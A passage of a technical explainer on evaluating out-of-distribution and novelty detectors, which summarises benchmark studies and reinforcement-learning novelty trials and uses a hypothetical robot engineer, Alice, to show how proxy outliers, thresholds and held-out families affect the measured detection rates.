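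Alice faces the same problem if her borrowed recordings of snow include patches where the grass shows through. A perfect detector would pass those patches, so she would record a detection rate below 100%. She should look at every cell in the test set, at least for the near families. Bitterwolf and colleagues did this for NINCO, showing a classifier's five best guesses beside each image to help them remember the thousand normal classes. They dropped any image they weren't sure about.

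### Results by class and the unit tests

The NINCO collection ("No ImageNet Class Objects") has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the miss rate for each class. A mean over all 64 would not show which classes a detector misses most. They use FPR95 in the same sense as Alice. Their best detector combined the Mahalanobis score with a network pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet. It missed 98% of the fur seals, 84% of the doughnuts, which the network confused with bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, which it confused with burritos.

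They also made 17 synthetic "unit tests", each with 400 very simple images that any good detector ought to reject, such as plain black, white or grey frames. They suggest that a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images, though users can set their own limit. They also suggest reporting the number of failed tests separately from the average for natural photographs.

Many detectors failed. With the pre-trained network ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey frame as normal. It accepted only 2.8% of single-coloured frames in general, which was low enough to pass that test, so a tester who had tried only random colours would have missed the fault. The Mahalanobis score and two other scores that do well on natural photographs each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. A camera produces a black frame when something covers the lens,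 so this weakness could easily matter in practice.

Alice can easily make equivalent test cases. She can set all the sensor readings to zero, or to their maximum, and check that the alarm goes off. A sensor that freezes at its last value is harder to detect, because each reading is normal by itself. A detector that scores one cell at a time will miss it every time, and Alice will learn from the test that she needs a separate check for readings that never change.

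### One threshold for every family

Alice has to run all these tests at the threshold she will use. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to benchmarks that let the threshold differ between outlier collections, and they show the effect on ODIN with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. When they set the threshold separately for each collection so that false alarms and misses were equally common, both rates were 4.7% for Tiny ImageNet, 4.4% for scenes and 18.5% for house numbers. Setting thresholds this way requires knowing which outliers will appear. At the single threshold that allows 5% false alarms, ODIN missed 50.9% of house numbers.

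The objection applies to one of the two versions of FPR95. When outliers are the positive class, the threshold has to catch 95% of each collection, so it changes with the collection. In Alice's first example, she would have to lower it to 12 to catch 95% of the water cells. If every snow cell scored above 20, she could leave it at 20 for snow. The robot can't switch between the two thresholds because it doesn't know what it will meet next. The other version sets its threshold from normal data, so the threshold is the same for every collection.

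Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also propose a metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), for detectors whose scores lie between 0 and 1. They plot the false alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold, measure the area under each curve, and take the average:

AUTC = (area under the false alarm curve + area under the miss curve) / 2.

Lower is better, and a detector that guesses gets 0.5. The calculation is simpler than it looks. The area under the false alarm curve equals the average score of the normal inputs, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the average score of the outliers. Three invented detectors illustrate how it behaves:

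| Detector | Scores of normal inputs | Scores of outliers | AUROC | AUTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.48 and 0.49 | 0.51 and 0.52 | 1 | 0.485 |
| C | 0 for nine in ten, 1 for the rest | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A and B have the same AUROC, but A has a better AUTC because the gap between its two groups of scores is wide. The AUTC can also be misleading, though, as detector C shows. C has the best AUTC, yet every threshold that catches its outliers also raises a false alarm on a tenth of the normal inputs, while A can avoid false alarms. Something similar happened with real detectors on Tiny ImageNet, where SNGP had a better AUTC than ODIN (26.4% against 33.6%, lower is better) but missed over three times as many outliers at 5% false alarms.

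Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that the AUTC changes if someone rescales the scores, and that it weights false alarms and misses equally. They recommend reporting it together with the error rates at a fixed threshold. Alice can use it to see how much a badly placed threshold would increase her detector's errors, but she needs the detection rates at her chosen threshold to know what the detector catches.

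### The sample and the network

Chance affects the results too. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) tested several sources of randomness in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*. They drew 100 random sets of 10,000 outlier images from a larger collection and computed the AUROC of seven scores on each set. The AUROCs varied by only 0.5 to 1.5 points, and the ranking of the scores barely changed.

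Retraining the network mattered far more. Szyc and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. With house numbers as the outliers, the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score differed by 50 points between the best network and the worst, so the same score could rank first or last among the seven scores. Scores computed from the network's output were steadier in that test, and the softmax score varied by only 3.3 points. But across eight text classifiers trained to sort news articles, the softmax score varied by 36 points.

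Alice will therefore get nearly the same result from thousands of snow cells as from thousands of others in the same recordings, but results from only a handful of cells will vary more. If she has 50 cells of a terrain and the detector catches 45, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. She also can't infer much about one trained network from the results of another. Szyc and colleagues recommend several training runs and a confidence interval, which is right for comparing methods. But Alice will deploy a single network, so she has to test that one, and test again whenever she retrains it.

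### A test plan for the robot

Alice can now put her test together by sorting the outliers into families and deciding which families' results she will see while she is still working on the detector.

| Group | Families for development | Families kept until the end |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Dry straw, clay | Moss, gravel path |
| Far | Snow, water | Tarmac, sand |
| Changed conditions in which the robot should stop | Wet grass | Frosted grass |
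| Unit tests | All readings at zero | All readings at maximum |
| Generated | One reading replaced at random | Sensors that contradict each other |

She then proceeds as follows:

1. Remove normal cells from every family, and remove any cell she can't classify.
2. Set the threshold once, from the calibration set and her false alarm budget, and leave it there for all the families.
3. Measure the detection rate for each family separately, and record how many cells it contains.
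4. Put the worst family at the top of the results. If the detector catches 99% of snow, 97% of water and 35% of straw, the average is 77%, but the figure she has to think about is 35%. When the worst family is also a small one, she should collect more cells of it before drawing conclusions, because the lowest of many noisy rates is partly bad luck.
5. Run the reserved families once, when she has finished changing the detector.

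Step 5 gives her the only rates that her choices haven't influenced. She will have adjusted the detector, perhaps without noticing, until it did well on straw and clay, and testing it on moss can show whether the improvement carries over. For the same reason, some tests use one dataset as normal, another to tune the threshold and a third to measure detection, and the organisers of some agent trials withhold the novelties from the builders. If the detector does badly on moss and she changes it in response, moss becomes a development family and she has to find a replacement.

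## How a threshold tuned on proxies misses a real hazard

Suppose Alice's novelty scores for normal cells follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Her only proxy outliers are snow cells, whose scores follow a bell curve of the same width with mean 8. Lava cells, which she has never recorded, would follow one of the same width with mean 2.5. Alice might put the threshold at 4, halfway between the normal and snow means, where the combined rate of false alarms and missed snow is lowest. The detector then raises about three false alarms per 100,000 normal cells and catches more than 99.99% of the snow, but it would catch only about 7% of the lava.

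If she had ignored the snow and allowed 1% false alarms, her threshold would have been 2.33, and the detector would have caught 57% of the lava. Both thresholds catch practically all the snow, so the higher one looks better when tested on snow, with far fewer false alarms and no measurable loss in detection.

The halfway rule gives different thresholds for different proxies, even though the detector and the lava stay the same:

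| Mean score of the proxies | Halfway threshold | False alarms | Proxies caught | Lava caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.003% | 99.997% | 7% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 99.4% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 93% | 84% |

Easy proxies tend to produce a lenient threshold. The detector that looks best in the fourth column is the worst one for lava. Hard proxies give a stricter threshold, but its 6.7% false-alarm rate isn't based on how many stops Alice can handle. She should therefore use proxies to choose the score and normal data to set the threshold. If a near family such as straw shows that the detector is weak, she can accept more false alarms, but she should do so openly by raising her false-alarm budget.

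This rule doesn't help if lava's scores look normal. If they also had a mean of 0, every threshold would have a detection rate equal to its false alarm rate, so Alice would need another score. Proxies can help her find one, but they can also lead her to a worse one.

### A third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) gave an early and broad demonstration of the problem in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. Their procedure, OD-test, takes normal data from one dataset, outliers for tuning the detector and its threshold from a second, and outliers for the test from a third. They used seven image collections, from handwritten digits to colour photographs of 96 by 96 pixels, and two kinds of random noise. They tested each detector on all 308 compatible triplets. For comparison, they also tuned and tested on outliers from the same collection, which gave 46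 pairs.

The most direct detector was an ordinary classifier trained to tell the normal images from the tuning outliers. It separated them almost perfectly, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a different collection. Half of the test images were normal, so guessing would give 50%. If the classifier still passed nearly all the normal images, it caught only a little over a third of the new outliers.

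Detectors with more freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers generally lost more accuracy. ODIN, which has few settings to tune, was the best method on the larger images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. Measuring the pixel distance to the nearest training images worked as well as or better than the other methods on small, simple images, but did about as well as guessing on larger ones. A more accurate image classifier did not give a better detector on average.

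These accuracies reflect faults in both the score and the threshold, because the tuning outliers influence both. Alice's first detector had a good score, with an AUROC of 0.96 for lava. On an equal mixture of normal cells and lava, its accuracy would be 53% with the threshold at 4 and 78% at 2.33. OD-test would record the 53%, and a reader might discard a usable score.

Researchers have disagreed about how much the choice of tuning outliers matters. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which introduced ODIN, found that for a network trained on CIFAR-10, settings tuned on one collection of outliers worked about equally well on others. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) repeated the test with CIFAR-100 and a different network, and found that the performance of both ODIN and the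 Mahalanobis score depended on the collection used for tuning.

*Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) compared the average AUROC over six outlier collections with the AUROC on an equal mixture of the six, for two detectors that need outliers for tuning. The two figures differed by more than three points. With a single fixed score they would be equal, because the AUROC on an equal mixture is the average of the six AUROCs. The detectors must therefore have used different settings for different collections, and nobody could choose those settings in advance for an unknown hazard.

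### Labelled anomalies that help and hurt

Ye and colleagues removed the threshold from the problem. They set it from normal data, at 5% false alarms, for every detector they tested. Any difference between two detectors therefore came from their scores. They call this difference the relative scoring bias. For a reference score s and another score s′, with thresholds τ and τ′ at the same false alarm rate, it is

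ξ(s, s′) = detection rate(s′, τ′) − detection rate(s, τ).

Despite the word "bias", a positive value means the second detector catches more anomalies. The value is specific to one kind of anomaly. If training on snow lowered lava's mean score from 2.5 to 1, with normal scores unchanged and 1% false alarms, the relative scoring bias for lava would be about −48 percentage points, but for snow it could still be positive.

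The study compared detectors that learn from normal data alone with detectors that also learn from one labelled kind of anomaly. The data were photographs of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), satellite measurements of soil and crops (StatLog), and radio measurements of mobile networks under normal use and four kinds of attack. In the clothing test, tops counted as normal. The detectors trained on 6,000 images of tops, and some also trained on 600 labelled images of another item. The table gives detection rates for Deep SVDD, which learns from tops alone, and Deep SAD, a version of it that also learns from labelled anomalies. In the last column, the labelled images are half shirts and half sneakers.

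| Garment in the test | Tops only | With shirts | With sneakers | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

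The shirt-trained detector did very well on shirts, pullovers and coats, but the same training made it miss two thirds of the boots. Shirts closely resemble tops, so learning to separate them changed the score a great deal, in a direction that has little to do with footwear. Sneakers look nothing like tops, and training on them improved the detection of other shoes and bags but left detection of most other garments unchanged.

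The radio data show the same pattern. Training on one labelled narrowband attack, which resembles normal use, raised detection of both narrowband attacks from almost nothing to 99% and 93%, but detection of the two wideband attacks fell from 99% to 38% and 50%. Training on a labelled wideband attack changed little, and the detector still missed at least 94% of narrowband attacks. On the satellite data, training on damp grey soil raised detection of grey soil from 45% to 92% and lowered detection of soil with vegetation stubble from 40% to 19%.

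The size of the loss also depends on the method. A detector that scores images by how badly a network reconstructs them caught 98% of boots before training on shirts and 90% after, a small loss compared with Deep SAD's. Detection of dissimilar anomalies can also get worse. Another method's detection of trousers fell from 32% to 11% when it was trained on sneakers, though the results varied a lot between runs.

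This result seems to contradict the advice to borrow outliers that resemble normal data, probably because the outliers were less varied. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed their networks to a huge, mixed collection, while Ye and colleagues used a single kind of anomaly. Adding sneakers to the shirts restored detection of boots, sandals and sneakers, but it didn't help with trousers, which resemble neither shirts nor sneakers, and their detection rate dropped to 5%. Alice should therefore expect the greatest harm from a small set of near proxies that all differ from normal cells in the same way.

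Ye and colleagues also worked out how much data one needs to estimate the relative scoring bias. The number of samples grows with 1/(α²ε²), where α is the share of anomalies among them and ε is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. The anomalies must be a representative sample of the kind being studied. Alice can therefore estimate the bias for snow and straw, but not for lava, because she has no examples of it.

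*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) includes a benchmark that addresses the same question. It labels some examples of one kind of anomaly, hides the rest in the unlabelled data, and then tests on a mixture of known and unknown kinds in proportions the tester controls. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) proposes adding synthetic anomalies to the known ones during training. The paper reports that this can improve detection of both known and unknown kinds, although it might be expected to dilute what the network learns from the real examples. The synthetic anomalies would help as the sneakers did, by covering directions that the labelled ones leave out, but the same risk would remain for anything neither group covers.

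### Features that do not show the hazard

Li and colleagues object more generally to detecting novelty with classifiers trained only to tell normal classes apart. Such a classifier can show that an input has unusual features or that its class is uncertain, but neither establishes whether the input comes from a different distribution. They consider the approach itself misspecified and don't expect better scores to fix it.

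To find out how much information the features hold, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that sees the features of both normal images and the outliers in question, which no real detector can do. They ran it on four networks trained on ImageNet. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups on the difficult outlier collections. They count its remaining error as irreducible, because a score computed from the same features would have no other information to use.

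"Irreducible" is a little too strong. The Mahalanobis score is not linear in the features, so a linear oracle does not strictly limit its performance, and earlier layers of the network may hold information that the last one has discarded. The oracle still gives a useful estimate, and it reveals a second source of error. The Mahalanobis score did much worse than the features would allow because it also counts directions that don't matter for the given outliers. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, the AUROC rose by more than ten points on average.

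Choosing those directions required the outliers, and the best directions for one collection made the score worse on others. Alice made the same mistake with greenness and heat. She can use proxies to learn which features set them apart, but she has to guess whether lava will differ in the same features.

Their experiment with unseen dogs shows the first kind of error clearly. The classifier was 95% accurate on the airplanes, cats and trucks it had learned, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The novelty score had an AUROC of 0.537, so no threshold could have made it useful, and Alice's calibration set would not have revealed the problem.

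Li and colleagues then go through the usual remedies:

- Combining a feature score with an uncertainty score helped on textures for some networks, but not consistently on other outliers.
- Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure how unsure a model is about its own parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as normal data accumulate. In a test with three classes, detection got worse with more training data and approached that of a single ordinary model.
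- Larger networks with more pre-training did better, but slowly. The largest one still had more than 5% irreducible error on a difficult set of images from outside the ImageNet classes.
- A better model of the normal data did not reliably give a better detector. When they deliberately made a model of ImageNet features fit worse, by simplifying its covariance matrix, detection of that same set improved steadily.

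Their one-dimensional example explains the last result. Normal readings have mean 0, outliers have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact normal density flags readings far from 0 on either side, and at a 5% false alarm rate it catches 52% of the outliers. A detector with a badly wrong model, centred far below 0, flags only high readings and catches 64% at the same false alarm rate. If the outliers had a mean of −2 instead, the exact model would still catch 52%, but the wrong one would catch only about one in 7,000. Tuning on high outliers alone would therefore favour the wrong model.

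Outlier exposure can make a classifier worse at recognising known classes, which detection tests don't measure. Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier in the ordinary way and another with borrowed outliers. Exposure improved the detection of most new kinds of object, though not of handwritten digits. They then tested both classifiers on CIFAR-10's own classes in other photographs and in images with noise, fog or blur. The exposed classifier was more than ten percentage points less accurate on these images, and it was also less accurate on ordinary ones.

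This is a serious loss for Alice, because a perception system that mistakes wet grass for dirt will send wrong rewards to the planner. She can avoid it by using one network to classify terrain and another to detect novelty. Shafaei and colleagues point out that nothing requires the two tasks to share a network. The separate detector would still flag some changed conditions as novel, but it would no longer damage the classifier.

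### What defenders can answer

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), a direct reply, accepts much of the criticism and also finds a wide gap between oracles and ordinary detectors on a different set of tests. But it traces at least one severe failure to a simpler cause, a benchmark that included a class from the training data among the supposed outliers. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, worse than guessing, and rose to 0.911 under a corrected protocol. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that detection is hopeless unless the test set has been checked.

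The criticism that detectors confuse novelty with doubt about the label applies to some scores more than others. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 networks and tested them separately against normal images that the classifier got right and those it got wrong. Scores that use more of the features, such as NNGuide and GRAM, separated novel images from both groups almost equally well. They were also nearly useless for spotting the classifier's own mistakes, as expected if they respond to something other than doubt about the label. The other half of the objection, that the features may not show the hazard, still applies to them.

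The best reply is that a network can be trained on more than the normal classes. Li and colleagues agree that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection. Models trained on images and text also learn about things that never appear in the normal data, and a user can name some of these. For six of eight such models, adding a list of words for things outside the normal classes raised the score on the outliers of *Fi-ImageNet-1k* by 1.4 to 8.7 points over the best score without a list. The benchmark's own analysis suggests that the size and choice of this list are the crucial factor, so the user still has to guess at the hazard when choosing the words.

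Li and colleagues themselves consider a separate class for "anything else" the most natural solution if its examples represent what will turn up later, which they say is often unrealistic. Their objection is therefore strongest where Alice's problem is hardest. It is weaker for an engineer who can describe the likely hazards, even roughly, and use a network that has learned the features that distinguish them. In either case, high detection rates on proxies do not show which features the next hazard will change.

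### Searching for outliers that pass

An engineer can make the proxies harder to detect. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, start from a collection of outliers and search for variations that a detector accepts as normal. They use three kinds of variation. The first moves, rotates, scales or slants the image, the second changes its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and the third draws new images from a generator trained on the collection. A handful of numbers controls the first two, and 64 control the generator.

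The search then works as follows:

1. Pick random values for these numbers, produce the image, and compute its novelty score.
2. Change the values slightly and score the new image.
3. If the score is lower, keep the change. If it is higher by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d), measured in standard deviations of the normal scores. A rise of one standard deviation survives 37% of the time.
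4. Repeat this 2,000 times, and record the image with the lowest score along the way.

Accepting some changes for the worse keeps the search from getting stuck at the first weak spot it finds. Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 such searches per test, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The table gives AUROCs for four detectors that detect ordinary house numbers almost perfectly. The last three columns use only the worst images that the searches found.

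| Detector (AUROC, %) | Ordinary house numbers | Moved or distorted | Recoloured | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 99.7 | 75.1 | 95.3 | 62.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.3 | 74.7 | 48.4 | 16.9 |
| SNGP | 99.4 | 76.1 | 89.2 | 48.8 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |

The first column would not help in choosing between these detectors. The Mahalanobis detector was tuned on other house numbers, but it still ranked most of the generated ones as more normal than real CIFAR-10 images. It tended to accept pink and cyan pictures. CSI probably did well because it trains on distorted and recoloured images. But on photographs of faces, its AUROC fell from 89.0% to 48.4% with generated images.

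The searches also found known faults, which supports the method. Three weaker detectors, including PixelCNN++, already ranked nearly all images of house numbers as more normal than the CIFAR-10 images. Earlier researchers had found that this happened because the detectors score simple pictures as more normal, and the search, as expected, produced blurred images of almost a single colour.

A searched AUROC measures performance on the worst images among the ten million or so that the search scored. It is not a detection rate, because the robot will not meet a snowfield that someone has optimised against it. Yoon and colleagues also searched only around known outliers, so a search that starts from snow will probably never reach lava. The search is still useful to Alice because it can reveal the detector's weak spots. If slightly warmer snow passes as dirt, she learns that the detector hardly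 uses heat, which also applies to other hot or cold terrains.

She can run such a search on her own sensor readings by varying the temperature, brightness and tilt of a snow cell within the range where it would still be snow. At the speeds Yoon and colleagues list, computing ten million scores would take about half an hour with a simple detector and three days with CSI. If she finds a weakness and trains against it, she has to measure all the other families again, because the new examples are labelled anomalies of one kind and can do the same damage as the shirts.

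Detectors with similar designs tended to have the same weaknesses, while outlier exposure and CSI each caught the images the other handled worst. This is a reason to run two dissimilar detectors together, giving each half of the false alarm budget.

### Leaving out one family at a time

The search is an occasional stress test. The routine check is simpler, and Alice should repeat it whenever outliers have influenced the detector. She fits the detector on some outlier datasets and tests it on one that was not used for fitting. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) recommends this check because developers usually fit a detector to outliers from one dataset and validate it on other samples from the same dataset, so the detector can pass by learning to recognise the dataset. The paper argues that this practice has inflated the reported gains from fitting several scores together. It presents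 its rule as new to the field, although OD-test had already separated the outliers used for fitting from those used for testing in much the same way.

For Alice, a dataset is a family of proxies. She goes through her development families as follows, and leaves the reserved ones alone:

1. Group the families that are close relatives, such as snow and frost, or recordings from the same borrowed sensor. They have to leave together.
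2. Remove one group and redo every step that used outliers, including any training, without it.
3. Set the threshold from the calibration set, at the usual budget.
4. Measure the detection rate for the group she removed.
5. Put the group back, remove the next one, and continue until each has had its turn.
6. Do the same measurements for a score that used no outliers at all.

Suppose her three families are moss, clay and hot tarmac, and she uses her earlier detector, which adds the squared difference in greenness to w times the squared difference in heat. Moss and clay are each four units away from the nearest terrain in greenness, and hot tarmac matches dirt in greenness but is four units hotter. She compares only w = 0 and w = 1, each at a 1% false alarm rate. With all three families in the tuning set, she chooses w = 1, which catches 87% of each family.

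| Family left out | w chosen from the other two | Detection rate when left out | Detection rate when included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moss | 1 | 87% | 87% |
| Clay | 1 | 87% | 87% |
| Hot tarmac | 0 | 1% | 87% |

The last row shows that the good result for tarmac depended on having tarmac among her proxies. Nothing in moss or clay would have led her to use heat, and she may also be missing some other property that none of her three families changes. She should look at each row, because the average of the three left-out rates, 58%, would hide this.

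Step 6 gives Alice an untuned score to compare with her tuned detector. It weights greenness and heat equally and catches 87% of every family, so tuning gained nothing here and could have made the detector miss nearly all the tarmac. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* makes this comparison with VarRatio, a score without adjustable constants, and reports that it beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks. Alice should keep a tuned detector only if it also beats the untuned one on families that were absent from the tuning.

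## Novelty thresholds in reinforcement-learning agents and robots

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, which label each picture separately. Alice's robot moves, so what it sees next depends on where it goes. Researchers have also tested novelty detectors on agents, most of them trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards through trial and error. The tests use gridworlds, video games, simulated robots and Monopoly, and they differ in how the researchers chose the threshold and whether the test novelties influenced that choice.

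### The world-model bound

Zollicoffer and colleagues object to all thresholds and propose an alarm that they say needs none. It uses DreamerV2, a world model that summarises the agent's history as h and encodes the current situation as z. The model can estimate z from h and the current image x together, from either alone, or from neither. The the symbol h₀ denotes an empty history.

The method compares these estimates using the KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P. It is the average of log(P/Q) under P, and it is zero when the two are identical. The alarm goes off when

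KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] > KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)].

Every term compares another estimate of z with the best-informed one, which uses both the history and the image. The left side is the surprise, or how much the image changes what the history predicted. The right side is how much closer an estimate from the image alone is to the best-informed estimate than one made with no information. A well-trained model in familiar surroundings predicts z well from the history, so the surprise stays small.

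Suppose z has only two values, "door open" and "door shut", and the agent turns its key. With the history and the image, the model is 99% sure which has happened. With the image alone it is 90% sure, and with neither it gives each value 50%. The right side is then 0.64 − 0.07 = 0.57. If the door opens, which the model predicted from the history with 95% probability, the left side is 0.02 and there is no alarm. If the door stays shut, the left side is 2.91 and the alarm goes off. A broken door was one of the novelties in the tests, and the surprise separated it from normal play with an AUROC of 0.94.

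### The threshold inside the comparison

The comparison has an implicit cut-off, even though nobody has to set one. In the door example, the alarm goes off for any outcome with a probability below 54% given the history. If the lock had always jammed one time in five, every jam would cause a false alarm. If z had 32 possible values instead of two, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other values, the cut-off would fall to 3.4% and the alarm would ignore the jams. DreamerV2's code has 32 variables with 32 values each, so the designers of the world model influenced the cut-off without meaning to.

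The formal argument for the rule also relies on two assumptions about training: that the history alone predicts z perfectly and that the model matches the real environment. Even then, the inequality holds only if the image alone gives a better estimate than no information. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the KL divergence is not a true distance, so the alarm can go off without novelty. They therefore call the bound a useful approximation, not a guarantee.

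The evidence that the bound works under normal conditions is empirical. Early in training, surprise is above the bound, so the agent would treat everything as novel. Later, surprise falls below the bound and stays there. Alice would have to run the same check on her own model, using normal data held out of training.

She could also move everything to the left side, which gives an ordinary novelty score with a threshold of zero. She could then record the highest score in each normal episode and choose the threshold from the false alarm rate she can accept. If zero gave one false alarm in 10,000 episodes when she could accept one in 100, she could lower the threshold to detect more novelties.

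The bound does not suit world models that use diffusion to generate the next image directly, because they have no code z. For these, Zollicoffer and colleagues went back to the average pixel difference, which needs a threshold. For a model based on transformers, they had to find stand-ins for some of the bound's terms. In the video game Freeway, the average delay before the alarm then rose from less than 0.01 steps to between 2.8 and 13.4 steps, depending on the novelty.

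### False alarms and delays

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in MiniGrid (small gridworlds), four Atari games and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite. They changed each environment and let the agents continue without retraining. They mainly compared their method with RIQN, which predicts the next observations and adds up its prediction errors over time. The table gives the average detection delay, in steps from the moment the novelty could first be noticed.

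| Change | Bound: delay | Bound: AUROC | RIQN: delay | RIQN: AUROC | RIQN: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | under 0.01 | 0.99 or more | 2.9 | 0.938 | 24% |
| MiniGrid: lava appears | 0.1 | 0.732 | under 0.01 | 0.760 | 52% |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | 52.6 | 0.708 | 347.5 | 0.505 | 17% |
| SeaQuest: gravity increases | 45.8 | 0.949 | 157.3 | 0.390 | 43% |
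| Cartpole: heavier pole | 51.9 | 0.799 | 6.2 | 0.915 | up to 68% |

The bound's best result was a false alarm rate of at most 1% in every environment, but the paper does not define the rate's unit. If RIQN had raised alarms independently on 17% of steps in Boxing, its first alarm would have come after about six steps, not 347. The rate may count something other than single steps, or the alarms may come in clusters. The unit matters a lot for Alice, because a false alarm on 1% of steps could mean one in most episodes.

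A detector that raises more false alarms will usually react sooner, so the delays are not comparable either. RIQN's short delay on Cartpole may mostly reflect how easily it triggers an alarm. A fair comparison would set all the methods to the same false alarm rate. The AUROCs avoid this problem, but those for the bound use only the left side of the inequality, so they don't test whether the right side is a good cut-off. The paper also doesn't report how often each method missed a novelty altogether.

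On some changes, no method worked well. When the joints of a simulated four-legged robot became much stiffer, the three AUROCs were between 0.41 and 0.51, and the bound took 113 steps on average to raise the alarm. In the lava gridworld, the alarm usually came as soon as lava was in view, early enough to stop. But Zollicoffer and colleagues remark that no threshold on the reconstruction error, even a tuned one, seemed to separate normal frames from frames with lava.

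The test novelties had some influence on the rival methods, because Zollicoffer and colleagues adjusted RIQN's threshold and drift setting, and the threshold of their own pixel-difference score, for each environment to improve the results. This should have helped the rivals. The bound had no such setting, and they finished developing it before they chose the Atari games and the control suite as tests, so those results are better evidence than the ones from MiniGrid.

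### Novelties kept from the developers

A stricter safeguard is to have people other than the agents' builders create the novelties. DARPA, the US defence research agency, organised its SAIL-ON programme this way. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes two groups, one that generates novelties for the evaluation and another that builds agents to detect and cope with them.

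Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe the trials from the evaluators' side. Their account, which uses a Monopoly simulator, dates from the programme's early years, soon after a public demonstration in 2020. Each trial is a tournament that starts with ordinary games. From some point on, every game contains the same kind of novelty. In a 40-game tournament, for example, the change might come in the tenth game. The agent's developers do not know when it will come, and the agent must signal when it is confident that the game has changed. It cannot go offline to retrain.

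The evaluators have a library of about 45 to 50 novelties, from ones that are easy to see, such as a third die, to ones that show up only in the statistics, such as a die that has become biased. The teams can practise with a public generator, but the evaluation uses a secret one.

The separation is not complete. The evaluators sometimes release a few of the novelties they have used, so that the teams can improve before they face the rest. The released novelties serve the same purpose as Alice's development families. The unreleased ones remain a fair test, but they come from the same evaluators and the same broad categories, so the teams can learn what kind of change to expect. An agent could also detect a novelty from a change in the format of the game's data, much as a network can recognise borrowed recordings by their sensor. The rules forbid this, but Kejriwal and Thomas rely on the teams'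 good faith to follow them.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluator's tests of one team's Monopoly agent. Each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents. Attribute novelties change a property of something on the board, such as its price or colour. Class novelties add new kinds of object, and representation novelties change the layout.

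| Novelty | Detection accuracy | Best competitor's detection accuracy | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3% | 80% | 70.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 61.5% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71.1% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 28.9% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3.3% | 75.0% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 81.6% |

These figures are much lower than the AUROCs in papers whose researchers chose their own novelties, although the two measures are not directly comparable. The last column shows that detection figures reveal little about harm. With hard representation novelties, the agent's detection accuracy was only 32%, but it won more games than in ordinary Monopoly, so its misses did little harm. With hard class novelties, its detection accuracy was below 50% and its win rate fell from 76.5% to 28.9%. By the definition used here, only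 the hard class novelties contain hazards, and an average over all the novelties would mix the two groups.

### Correctly detected trials in NovPhy

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of trial to Angry Birds, a game in which the player launches birds from a slingshot at pigs. It combines eight novelties, such as inverted gravity or a fan that blows objects sideways, with five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, and has 40 trials for each of the 40 combinations. Each trial has 1 to 40 normal tasks followed by 40 novel ones.

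The main measure is the share of correctly detected trials (CDT). A trial is correctly detected if the agent raises no alarm during the normal tasks and at least one during the novel tasks. A second measure, the detection delay, is the number of novel tasks up to and including the first alarm, averaged over the correctly detected trials.

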